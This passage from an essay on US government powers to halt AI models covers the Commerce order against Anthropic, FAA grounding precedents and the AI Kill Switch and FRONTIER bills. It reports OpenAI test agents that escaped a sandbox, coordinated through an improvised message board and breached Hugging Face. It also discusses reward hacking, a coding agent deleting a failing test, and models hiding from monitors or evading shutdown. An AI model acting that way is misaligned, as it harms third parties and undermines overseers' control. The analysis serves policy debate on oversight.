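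Even a sincere order would have stretched the law. Congress wrote the export rules to keep technology from foreign adversaries, and Commerce used them to make an American company improve a product for all its customers, including Americans. This was mission drift, although its purpose was safety and it was therefore not one of the four secondary uses that critics fear most. It happened partly because Congress had not passed a law for the problem officials thought they faced.

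### The executive order that declined to require a licence

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was supposed to set out how the government would deal with powerful new models. An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days to test them, but industry leaders objected that this would slow American companies in their competition with China, according to R Street. The final version cut the period to 30 days and made it voluntary.

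*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to show such a model to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and to select those partners with officials.

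Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The section creates no licence requirement, but it does not forbid agencies to use powers they already have, and section 5 expressly leaves those powers intact. It is therefore narrower than the bar on mandatory approval that a White House official later described to Axios. Commerce did not violate the order when it imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under the 2018 act, although the order had seemed to rule out such a requirement.

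The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer could decline to take part in the voluntary scheme, and that 30 days might be too short to find a problem. The threshold for hacking ability is also classified, so unlike the published limits on chips, it could be changed to include or exclude a particular company's model without outsiders knowing.

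### GPT-5.6 and release by request

OpenAI was the next company to have a release held back. In late June the White House's cyber and science offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners while the government worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

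OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this sort of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps good tools from developers and cyber defenders. The company accepted the delay as the quickest way to a full release. CAISI tested the model further, with OpenAI's engineers in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July, just under two weeks after the preview began.

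The request to OpenAI makes it less likely that the administration was singling out Anthropic in June, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the Pentagon and still had to wait. OpenAI was treated more gently, but it had shown officials the model for a month beforehand and agreed to the limits. Anthropic had also allowed testing before release, but the problem with its model appeared after the model was public. The two cases differ too much to show how much political favour mattered.

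A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Both descriptions may be accurate. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but when it was deciding whether to do so, Commerce had taken a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier.

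An informal request is in some ways easier to misuse than an order, because no official has to make a finding or cite a statute, and a court has no decision to review. A list of approved customers also lets officials do favours. A company that gets the best hacking model two weeks before its rivals can repair its own software first, and perhaps sell repairs to others. There is no sign that officials chose the 20 companies for political reasons, but they published no criteria that would let anyone test this.

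Requests are flexible, and a short staged release is much less disruptive than a worldwide shutdown. But requests depend on companies believing that refusing would lead to something worse. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

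## Aircraft groundings and certification as a comparison

Aviation is a fairer test of stop powers than sanctions, tariffs or chip controls, which critics cite because they drifted. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground every aircraft of a given type in the United States within hours, and presidents care a lot about aircraft manufacturers. If drift were inevitable for technical stop powers over major industries, we would expect this one to have drifted by now. There seems to be no documented case of the FAA grounding an aircraft type to win a trade concession or help a domestic company, although a president threatened something close to it in 2026.

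### How the FAA can stop an aircraft

The legal standard for using the FAA's emergency power is surprisingly loose. The U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders* section lets the agency's administrator issue an immediate order, without notice, when he or she "is of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety. The agency must then immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency. FAA orders normally have to include the findings of fact behind them, but the emergency clause applies "without regard to this part" of the law, so a lawyer could argue that emergency orders don't have to include them.

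On paper, that gives an official more freedom than IEEPA, which requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat". But the subject is more tightly limited, because "safety in air commerce" is much narrower than "national security" or "the economy". It would be hard, for example, to present a trade deficit as a danger to passengers.

The FAA can also suspend or revoke certificates. A manufacturer needs one for each aircraft design (a type certificate), and airlines and pilots need their own. The procedure for this is stricter, and certificate holders can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents.

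| | Emergency order | Suspending or revoking a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What the FAA must decide | An air-safety emergency requires immediate action | After an investigation, safety and the public interest require it |
| Warning | None needed | Reasons in advance, and a chance to answer except in an emergency |
| Review | Federal appeals court, usually on a petition within 60 days | NTSB, then a federal appeals court |
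| Effect during review | Order applies unless the court suspends it for good cause | Appeal suspends the order unless the FAA declares an emergency |

If the FAA declares an emergency, the certificate holder has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review that declaration, and the board must answer within five days. The board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days, whereas Anthropic waited 200 days for a ruling in Washington on its supply-chain label. According to the U.S. Code, the board need not accept the FAA's findings of fact. Courts must accept those findings if substantial evidence supports them, under the Code's *Judicial review* section.

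A quick review can still offer little protection. Congress added the five-day procedure in 2000. AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"* reports that 24 pilots and other certificate holders used it in its first six months, and none succeeded. The FAA may have had good cases against all 24, but a developer should not count on a similar board for relief.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS pushed it down. The following week the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to handle such a fault.

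The agency's analysts then estimated that, without a change to MCAS, the fleet would have another 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which it expected to have ready by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft over the next few months, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

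On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China, the European Union, Canada and dozens of other countries grounded the aircraft while the FAA continued to say it was safe. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) describes the American grounding on 13 March as a retreat from that position. President Trump announced the grounding, though the FAA's acting administrator signed the order.

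The order was short and made fairly modest claims about what the agency knew. FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) cites new information from the wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after take-off, and refined satellite data on its flight path. Together, these suggested "the possibility of a shared cause" with the Lion Air crash. The FAA could act without proof, but it needed physical evidence that investigators in several countries could examine.

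The order let aircraft already in the air finish their flights and allowed permits for flights without passengers, such as a trip to a repair base. It had no end date. The government published the full text five days later, with the name and telephone number of an official who would answer questions, but Commerce kept its letter to Anthropic secret.

The FAA waited three days after the second 737 Max crash to ground the plane, although the Transportation Department's inspector general found that engineers in the agency's Seattle office had recommended a grounding. One engineer's preliminary estimate put the risk of another crash at more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow, and an official said the analysis suggested a 25 percent chance of an accident within 60 days (NBC San Diego). Officials told the inspector general that they had wanted more detailed data first, and their emails from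 those days support this, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. The inspector general concluded that waiting was normal practice at the FAA but called it "outdated" (CNN, 2023).

The foreign regulators probably helped by protecting their own passengers and by making it embarrassing for the FAA to keep waiting. A regulator that suspected the US government of protecting Boeing could act without US permission.

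The 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months. To fly the plane again, an American airline had to make the corrections in a published directive, train its pilots and carry out maintenance. The FAA also said it would restrict foreign aircraft whose home regulators did not require the same changes or equally safe ones (FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020)). These conditions addressed the fault behind the crashes and applied to every American operator, so officials had little to bargain over, unlike in the settlement over Fable 5.

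### A regulator too close to Boeing

The MAX case is much better evidence of a regulator acting too late than of one stopping too much. The House committee blamed "regulatory capture", in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Readers might discount that label because Democratic staff wrote the report, but the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General also found that weaknesses in how the FAA certified aircraft and delegated work had hindered its oversight of the MAX. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf because they know the aircraft best and the agency has too few engineers to check everything.

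People also move between the regulator and the industry. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety at the time of the crashes, left the agency in 2013 for a trade group that represents Boeing, then returned in 2017. He played no part in certifying the MAX. But the committee says that in February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to its leaders as a "one-off". He later told the committee's staff that he did not know the details of the analysis predicting 15 more crashes.

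The problem persisted, at least in part, after the crashes. Five years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged those processes ineffective.

An AI regulator would face the same temptation. It would need to hire people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate. It would also depend on those companies for access and computing power.

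The FAA left the 737 MAX in service when it had only a statistical forecast, and grounded it after a second crash produced wreckage to compare with the first. An official deciding whether to halt a training run would have no such physical evidence. Waiting for hard data makes a pretextual order less likely, because engineers will ask where the data are. But waiting also led to deaths in the MAX case, and a regulator with the same habit might never halt a training run.

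### The threat to decertify Canadian aircraft

On 29 January 2026 President Trump wrote that the United States was decertifying the Global Express, a business jet made by Canada's Bombardier, and all other aircraft made in Canada. He also threatened a 50 percent tariff. Both were to last until Canada certified four business jets from Gulfstream, an American competitor. A White House official later said decertification would cover only future deliveries, according to Travel Tomorrow.

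Each country's regulator certifies the aircraft its own companies build, and other countries check that work before accepting it. Canada used to approve American aircraft almost automatically. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, says it became stricter after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. He told The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that Canada had withheld approval of Gulfstream jets because fuel might freeze in their systems. The FAA had used an exemption to certify the jets first and deal with icing later.

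The president called this protectionism. Canada does have an interest in protecting Bombardier, and one of the jets had been waiting since its American approval in 2018. But the FAA also had doubts about icing. It gave Gulfstream until the end of 2026 to prove that the fuel systems of two of the models work properly in icing conditions, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Canada approves latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat*.

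Canada certified two of the jets on 15 February, 17 days after the threat, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Approves Some Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026). It certified the other two later that month. The transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, rejected suggestions that American pressure had influenced the approvals. He may be right about the engineers' reasons, but the approvals followed years of delay, so their timing makes it hard to believe the threat had no effect.

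The FAA never carried out the threat to decertify Canadian aircraft. It appears to have the legal power to decertify aircraft for safety reasons but not economic ones, according to *Trump threatens Canada with aircraft tariffs, decertification over Gulfstream approvals* (Shepardson and Lampert, 2026). An FAA official would also have had to sign a safety finding about aircraft that the agency had approved and that nobody was calling dangerous. Decertification would have hurt Americans too, since US airlines use Canadian-built aircraft on many regional routes.

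We can't tell how much these obstacles mattered in February, because Canada's approvals removed the stated reason for the threat before anyone had to carry it out. A second dispute is slightly more informative. On 7 September, after trade talks had collapsed, the president wrote that Bombardier could no longer sell aircraft in the United States unless it built them there (Reuters' *Trump says Canada's Bombardier cannot sell in US unless it builds there* (2026)). This was open industrial policy, and the closest it came to a safety finding was a claim that the company's products "aren't good enough". Two days later there was no executive order, tariff notice or FAA action to enforce it, according to Fliegerfaust's *Can Washington exclude a Canadian aircraft manufacturer from the United States*. Bombardier buys engines from GE Aerospace and Honeywell, and an analyst quoted by CP24 (2026) expected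 American suppliers to lobby on Bombardier's behalf.

The law therefore seems to have kept the FAA's power from being used in a trade dispute, but it did not stop the president from threatening to use it. Most of the pressure in January may have come from the tariff, since a president could impose one without the FAA. If any country relaxed its safety standards, it was probably Canada, whose independent checks had become stricter because of an American failure.

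### What AI would have to build

The wording of the emergency statute limits the FAA to safety but otherwise explains little of its record. The people and institutions around the agency probably explain more, and AI has only partial equivalents of them.

Aviation has a system for investigating accidents. Indonesia and Ethiopia led the two MAX investigations, with help from the NTSB, the FAA and Boeing, so no single government controlled the evidence. AI has no equivalent system, although a recent case shows the value of one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early accounts described a single system that had strayed. The following month, as Perez recounts, OpenAI's technical report and a separate investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating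 and 700 had joined the attack. Both investigations were good, but no permanent body had a duty to investigate or the legal power to demand the records.

Aviation also has professional investigators at the NTSB, who do not work for the regulator and can contradict it. CAISI's testers work in the department that issued the order against Anthropic. It would be fairly easy to write a bill that moves the testers out of that department or creates a separate board with its own experts, but harder to find the experts.

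Foreign regulators can check an American aircraft because airlines fly it in their countries. Foreign AI agencies can likewise test a released model, but only while they have access, which the UK's AI Security Institute lost in June. They would have even less to examine during training, when the model is in a data centre abroad and no customer has it. China could form its own view of an American training run, but few people in Washington would trust a Chinese request to halt one.

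The FAA rarely grounds whole fleets. Before the MAX, it had last grounded a new aircraft type in 2013, after battery fires on the Boeing 787. But it routinely inspects factories, issues safety directives and acts against individual certificates. This work gives its staff practice and shows airlines and their lawyers what an ordinary case looks like, which makes an unusual one easier to notice. CAISI's evaluations are the closest equivalent in AI, but they are tests rather than orders. An AI regulator could build a comparable record by using smaller powers, such as requiring a repair or a further test, without halting training runs for practice.

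## The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to slow, restrict or shut down a powerful AI model. According to Perez, no earlier American proposal would have given a public authority power over an AI system in operation. Officials had acted against Anthropic under export and procurement laws that Congress wrote for other problems. Because this bill was written specifically to stop AI models, it shows how much room for drift remains when a law is drafted for the right problem.

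Lieu's office published the sponsor's 13 July draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The introduced version has the same long title in the official record, and its thresholds, deadlines and fines match the draft's, judging by the summary in PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. By 19 October the bill had twelve cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and was still in committee. Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants Congress to pass the shutdown powers before the new members arrive in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

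The bill would make large developers keep the technical ability to stop a model, and let the secretary order them to use it. Keeping the ability should be easy when customers reach the model over the internet, since Anthropic switched off two such models in an evening. An opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, calls the required switch a backdoor that attackers would exploit. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found a serious flaw a year later. But under the bill, the company would hold the switch, not the government. The secretary's power to give orders matters much more for mission drift than the requirement to keep a switch.

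### Which companies and models it covers

For the bill to apply to a model, the computing power used to develop it must cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. The developer must also offer such technology to others, for example through a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

Better algorithms let developers train more capable models without crossing any fixed threshold. A threshold set in dollars also loosens as computing gets cheaper, since $100 million buys twice as many operations if cloud prices halve. It therefore makes sense to let someone revise the limit.

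The bill gives the secretary much more freedom than that requires. The secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technologies within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, so Congress's figures might last only three months. The secretary must consider factors such as the burden on small businesses and the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI in national security, but may also consider any other factor "the Secretary determines relevant". The bill sets no minimum or maximum for the new thresholds.

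CyberScoop complains that CISA would have too much discretion and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger. Both complaints are reasonable, but they conflict, because an agency needs discretion to replace a poor measure with a better one.

Having to write a rule would constrain the secretary somewhat. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule and answers comments on it, so the secretary could not add a single developer overnight, as Commerce can with an "is informed" letter. But ninety days is very little time for this, and CISA might try to skip the comments on its first rule. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also decide which security incidents count. The draft doesn't give CISA that power. If it did, one official could rewrite both the list of companies and the grounds for stopping them.

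The revenue test works badly for new models. If the $500 million has to come from the model itself, a developer is exempt for the calendar year in which it releases the model. Fable 5's developer, for example, would be exempt in 2026 because the model came out that June and had earned nothing in 2025. A court would more likely count revenue from all of a company's models above the compute threshold, since the other reading would exempt models when they are newest and least understood. Even then, the law wouldn't cover a company that trained an extremely powerful model but had no revenue from models above the threshold.

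### What counts as an incident

The secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred before giving an order. This trigger is narrower than a threat to national security, because something must already have happened. The bill lists four kinds of incident and excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.

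| Incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a model down | None |
| Conduct by a model that its developer or operator did not intend | Ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
| A model concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None |
| A "loss-of-control scenario" | None |

It makes sense not to require harm in every case, because a model that hides things from its monitors is alarming before it has hurt anyone, and waiting for ten deaths would defeat the purpose. But without a harm requirement, the definitions have to separate dangerous failures from trivial ones.

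The AI Kill Switch Act defines a loss-of-control scenario too loosely. The definition covers any case in which a model pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill gives four examples: disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and getting unauthorised access to its own weights. These are serious, but the bill introduces them with the word "including", so they don't limit the definition.

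Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to repair a program, and the agent deletes the test that the program was failing. Nobody intended the agent to pursue a clean test result instead of a working program, so this arguably meets the definition. Shutting down a model over it would be absurd, and the requirement of a proportionate response should prevent that, but the secretary could still lawfully issue some kind of order. Any large developer probably has many such episodes in its records, so an official looking for a pretext could find one quickly.

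The words "developer or operator" create a different problem, because the two may want different things. If a military user told Claude to help with mass surveillance and Claude refused, as Anthropic intended, it would be disobeying its operator in a high-stakes setting. The definition more naturally excludes any goal that either party intended. But the Pentagon had already treated Anthropic's usage limits as a security risk, and a secretary who agreed could count a goal as unintended just because the operator didn't intend it. The secretary could then use a company's ethical restrictions as evidence that it had lost control of its model.

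### Would the Hugging Face breach count?

Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face breach. CyberScoop objects that the testing exclusion leaves out the incidents that alarmed lawmakers. The dates help explain the mismatch. The draft is dated 13 July, the last day of the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the drafters are very unlikely to have had the breach in mind. After the disclosure, the sponsors had two days to change the exclusion, but PolicyRisk's summary suggests they left it in.

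The breach began during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the models in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, and turned off some safeguards to show the models' full abilities. From 8 July, agents used a flaw in a software-package service to reach the internet. They found exposed passwords and other credentials, and between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

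The exclusion can plausibly be applied in two ways. Under the first reading, the agents were taking a structured test throughout, so nothing they did counts. Under the second, the test ended when they left the sandbox, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part and its live servers were not a test environment. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports the second reading, because it requires "a controlled environment". But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue for the first.

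The second reading seems better. The exclusion presumably exists so that developers can test models hard without triggering a shutdown, and that purpose doesn't require protecting developers when a test damages someone else's computers. Still, the wording would let a secretary treat such a breach as an incident at one company and as a test at another.

Even if the exclusion didn't apply, it would be open to dispute whether the agents' goal was intended. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test, which is roughly what OpenAI wanted, although it had not intended them to attack anyone. A strict lawyer could say that they pursued an intended goal by unintended means. A court would probably reject that distinction, because the bill's examples of loss of control include subverting safeguards, but it would be better if Congress did so itself.

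The exclusion would also have applied when an order could have helped most. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders found agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff decided the test did not need to stop. All of this was still happening inside OpenAI's research systems during a test, so it would almost certainly not have been a covered incident.

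If it had been one, the bill would have given OpenAI 15 days to report it after becoming aware of it. That deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when OpenAI's agents were already inside Hugging Face. OpenAI did not link its models to the intrusion until 20 July, a week after it ended. By then, a shutdown order could only have prevented a repeat.

### How far the bill reaches unreleased models

OpenAI blamed the attack mainly on a research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI's commercial products would make it a covered company under the bill, and the prototype would then be covered technology if it cost enough to train. But if a court applied the tests for sales and outside access to each model separately, the bill would not cover the prototype.

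The bill's measures also suit a service that already has customers. The secretary could order a company to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), cut off access, suspend particular users or shut the model down. The list does not mention training, so the bill would give the government little clear authority over a model still in training.

The secretary might get around this by arguing that an order that "may include" the listed measures may also include others. One listed measure, stopping all inference, might even be enough, because it would also halt reinforcement learning. In this common stage of training, a model attempts tasks, which is inference, and the developer's software adjusts the model according to how well it did.

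The exclusion covers testing but doesn't mention training. OpenAI's technical report describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, as common in both. An aggressive official could therefore treat ordinary misbehaviour during training as a loss of control. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, since their announcement is about deployed models, and a court might well reject it. But the gap could let officials intervene in training without the rules that a deliberate grant of that power would need.

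### From the order to the appeal

The secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence before acting. That makes a rash decision by the secretary less likely, but neither of the other two has to agree, and all three work for the president. The bill doesn't require an independent technical body to check the evidence.

The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This is one of the bill's best safeguards, because it gives a judge a standard for assessing the order. The bill also directs the secretary, when setting the rules for shutdown capability, to consider milder steps such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or returning to an earlier version. A comparable requirement helped Anthropic in its California case, but the procurement law in that case also required officials to explain in writing why milder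 measures would not work, which this bill does not.

After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of its activity), tell its users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. The secretary then checks, by inspection if necessary. Perez found no other American proposal that requires companies to preserve the weights and telemetry. With these preserved, the company can restart the model later, and a court or an investigator can look at what happened.

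A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company may also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

The same periods apply to emergency action against an aviation certificate, though nothing shows that the drafters copied them. In aviation, the NTSB, which is separate from the FAA, conducts the five-day review. Under the Act, the company would have to seek review from the same official who had just shut down its model. Treating silence as a refusal keeps the secretary from stalling, but it also lets the secretary refuse without giving reasons.

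The bill sets no deadline for the D.C. Circuit's decision. That court declined to suspend the Pentagon's label on Anthropic and took 200 days to rule. Defying an order while waiting would be very risky, because the secretary could impose fines of up to $20 million a day after notice and a hearing, or $4 billion over 200 days. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue from the technology. Other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day. The secretary must take good faith into account, so a company with a serious legal argument might pay less, but few boards would rely on that.

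Only the company under the order can use the appeal procedure. If it chose not to sue, its customers would have to find another basis for a lawsuit, as Legion LegalTech did in June.

The secretary must report to Congress on the finding, the measures ordered and the company involved. This is better than making members ask for the evidence, as they had to in June, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require the secretary to publish it. The bill also exempts everything nonpublic that a company submits under the act from freedom-of-information laws. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of an AI attack could help someone repeat it, but the exemption covers harmless material too. As a result, users would learn that an order existed but might not learn why it was issued.

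### No end date and no conditions for restarting

An order under the bill has no expiry date, and the secretary doesn't have to specify what the company must do to have it lifted. Perez proposes that stop orders include reasons and conditions for resuming, and that they lapse after a short period unless officials show a fresh need. The government would then have to keep justifying a shutdown, whereas the bill as written would leave the company to keep asking for relief.

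The bill's weakest point is probably that a secretary could issue an order for a good reason and later ask for something unrelated in return for lifting it. The bill requires the order itself to be proportionate, but it doesn't forbid payments or other concessions in exchange for relief. If a court found a shutdown proportionate in the first week, it might have no new decision to review by the tenth.

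Foreign governments have some reason to worry about this because many of their citizens and companies use American models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had recently asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch". The bill doesn't allow service to a country to be cut off because trade talks are going badly. But if a real incident had already led to a suspension there, a negotiator could make restoring service part of the talks.

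### Suspending users

A less noticed clause would require companies to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that they or the secretary identified as posing a risk of a covered incident. The clause also covers a risk of "a violation of law or the terms of service".

For serious crime this makes sense. If someone is using a model to attack a hospital's network, suspending that account is much better than shutting the model down for everyone. But terms of service are a company's own rules, and they can forbid things that are legal, such as using a chatbot to write campaign messages. The clause requires only a risk that someone will break them. A "use pattern" could also mean a type of question, so the secretary might identify a topic instead of a person.

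This clause leaves more room for content control than any other provision in the bill. It does not clearly let the secretary suspend users at will, because it requires companies only to build the capability, and the separate power to order its use depends on a covered incident. But a company might act on an informal list of accounts from its regulator without waiting for an order. If an incident occurred, the secretary could also argue that suspending loosely related users was part of a proportionate response. The bill gives those users no right to be told why they lost access and no appeal of their own.

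### Is a clear law safer than improvisation?

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors mainly argue that powerful AI systems can go rogue and that nothing now requires developers to be able to shut them down. Lieu also wants the government to have "clear authority and process" for a shutdown, and his office complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. His office cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, but that support is little guide to who should decide when to use it.

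The case for a clear procedure is strong. The bill's definitions are loose, but they are clearer than the secret letter about foreign military intelligence that Anthropic received. Under the bill, a company would at least know which official was responsible, what kind of event that official had to find, and which court could review the order.

The bill would leave the older laws in place. It has no clause making it the only way to stop an American model on safety grounds, so Commerce could send the same letter again. Officials who found the bill's procedure inconvenient could use a different power, as the administration did with tariffs when it moved to other laws within hours of losing under IEEPA.

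The bill's list of incidents does not include weak safeguards, although Lieu's office claims that the bill covers models with "insufficient guardrails" and addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the June order. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 when they got past its safeguards, and the government was worried mainly about what someone else might do later. The bill requires an incident that has already occurred outside testing, so officials with the same worry would probably fall back on export law.

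## Bills that would let government stop training

The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown, deals mostly with models already in use. Other proposals from the second half of 2026 would let officials or judges intervene earlier. Three are before Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

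Outside Congress, Anthropic has drafted a bill, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a mandatory waiting period between generations of models. Florida has asked a court to restrict OpenAI's development of new models.

The proposals differ in whether they would reach training or only release, and in who would do the testing.

| Proposal | What it could stop or slow | Who tests | Who decides |
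|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Development, release and internal use | Private verifiers | Commerce secretary |
| SAFE AI Act | The pace of development, internal use and release | Government evaluators inside the company | CAISI and the commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Private verifiers | Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's draft | Release and use | Private evaluators | A federal judge |
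| Amodei's plan | Risky training, and the use of a much stronger model to build the next | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company | The government |
| Florida's lawsuit | OpenAI's development of new models | Depends on the safeguards the court requires | A judge |

### A halt with a time limit

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, the same day the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced. Its five original cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. It still relies on private verifiers and a government power to block models, but it leaves in place stronger state laws, some of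 which the July bill would have overridden.

The July bill sets out in detail how an official could halt a training run. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The secretary would first have to find in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that it will materially contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

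- The model gives someone help that is not otherwise public with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This trigger leaves much less room for mission drift than "national security" does. A trade deficit, a politically offensive answer or a coding agent that deletes a failing test would not meet it. But officials would still have to forecast whether 50 people could die, and partway through a training run they might have only some early test results and the record of the previous model to go on. An official looking for a pretext would probably choose the weapons clause, because the evidence for it is the hardest to publish.

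The secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary determination. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require the full written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. The two orders could therefore stop a company's training for 135 days before the first renewal, which is a long time in AI development. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date.

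Renewals can become routine, as they did with the national emergencies that presidents have extended every year since 1979. That would be harder here, because the company could demand an expedited hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order. A developer losing millions of dollars a day would use that right, whereas nobody in particular had a strong reason to contest the yearly renewal of the Iran emergency. After the hearing, the company could go to the federal district court in Washington and then to the D.C. Circuit. The 45-day and 90-day limits matter partly because that appeals court took 200 days to rule on Anthropic's supply-chain label.

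The bill also addresses what a government could demand for lifting an order. Each order would have to state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have to end it once the company met those conditions or the risk passed. If a secretary later asked for a share of revenue, the company could challenge that in court as a condition the order did not contain. However, the secretary would write the conditions, and one as vague as "cooperate with the government on security standards", which resembles what Anthropic promised in June, would leave plenty to negotiate. Congress could reduce that problem by requiring every condition to address the risk in the finding.

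Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, half the maximum in the AI Kill Switch Act, and wilful violations would be crimes. Congress would receive every order, along with twice-yearly reports on how the power was used.

The July bill would bar federal officials from using any other law to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This directly addresses the problem of overlapping powers that the tariff cases exposed, but it might not have prevented the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get access, so he could have argued that his grounds were different.

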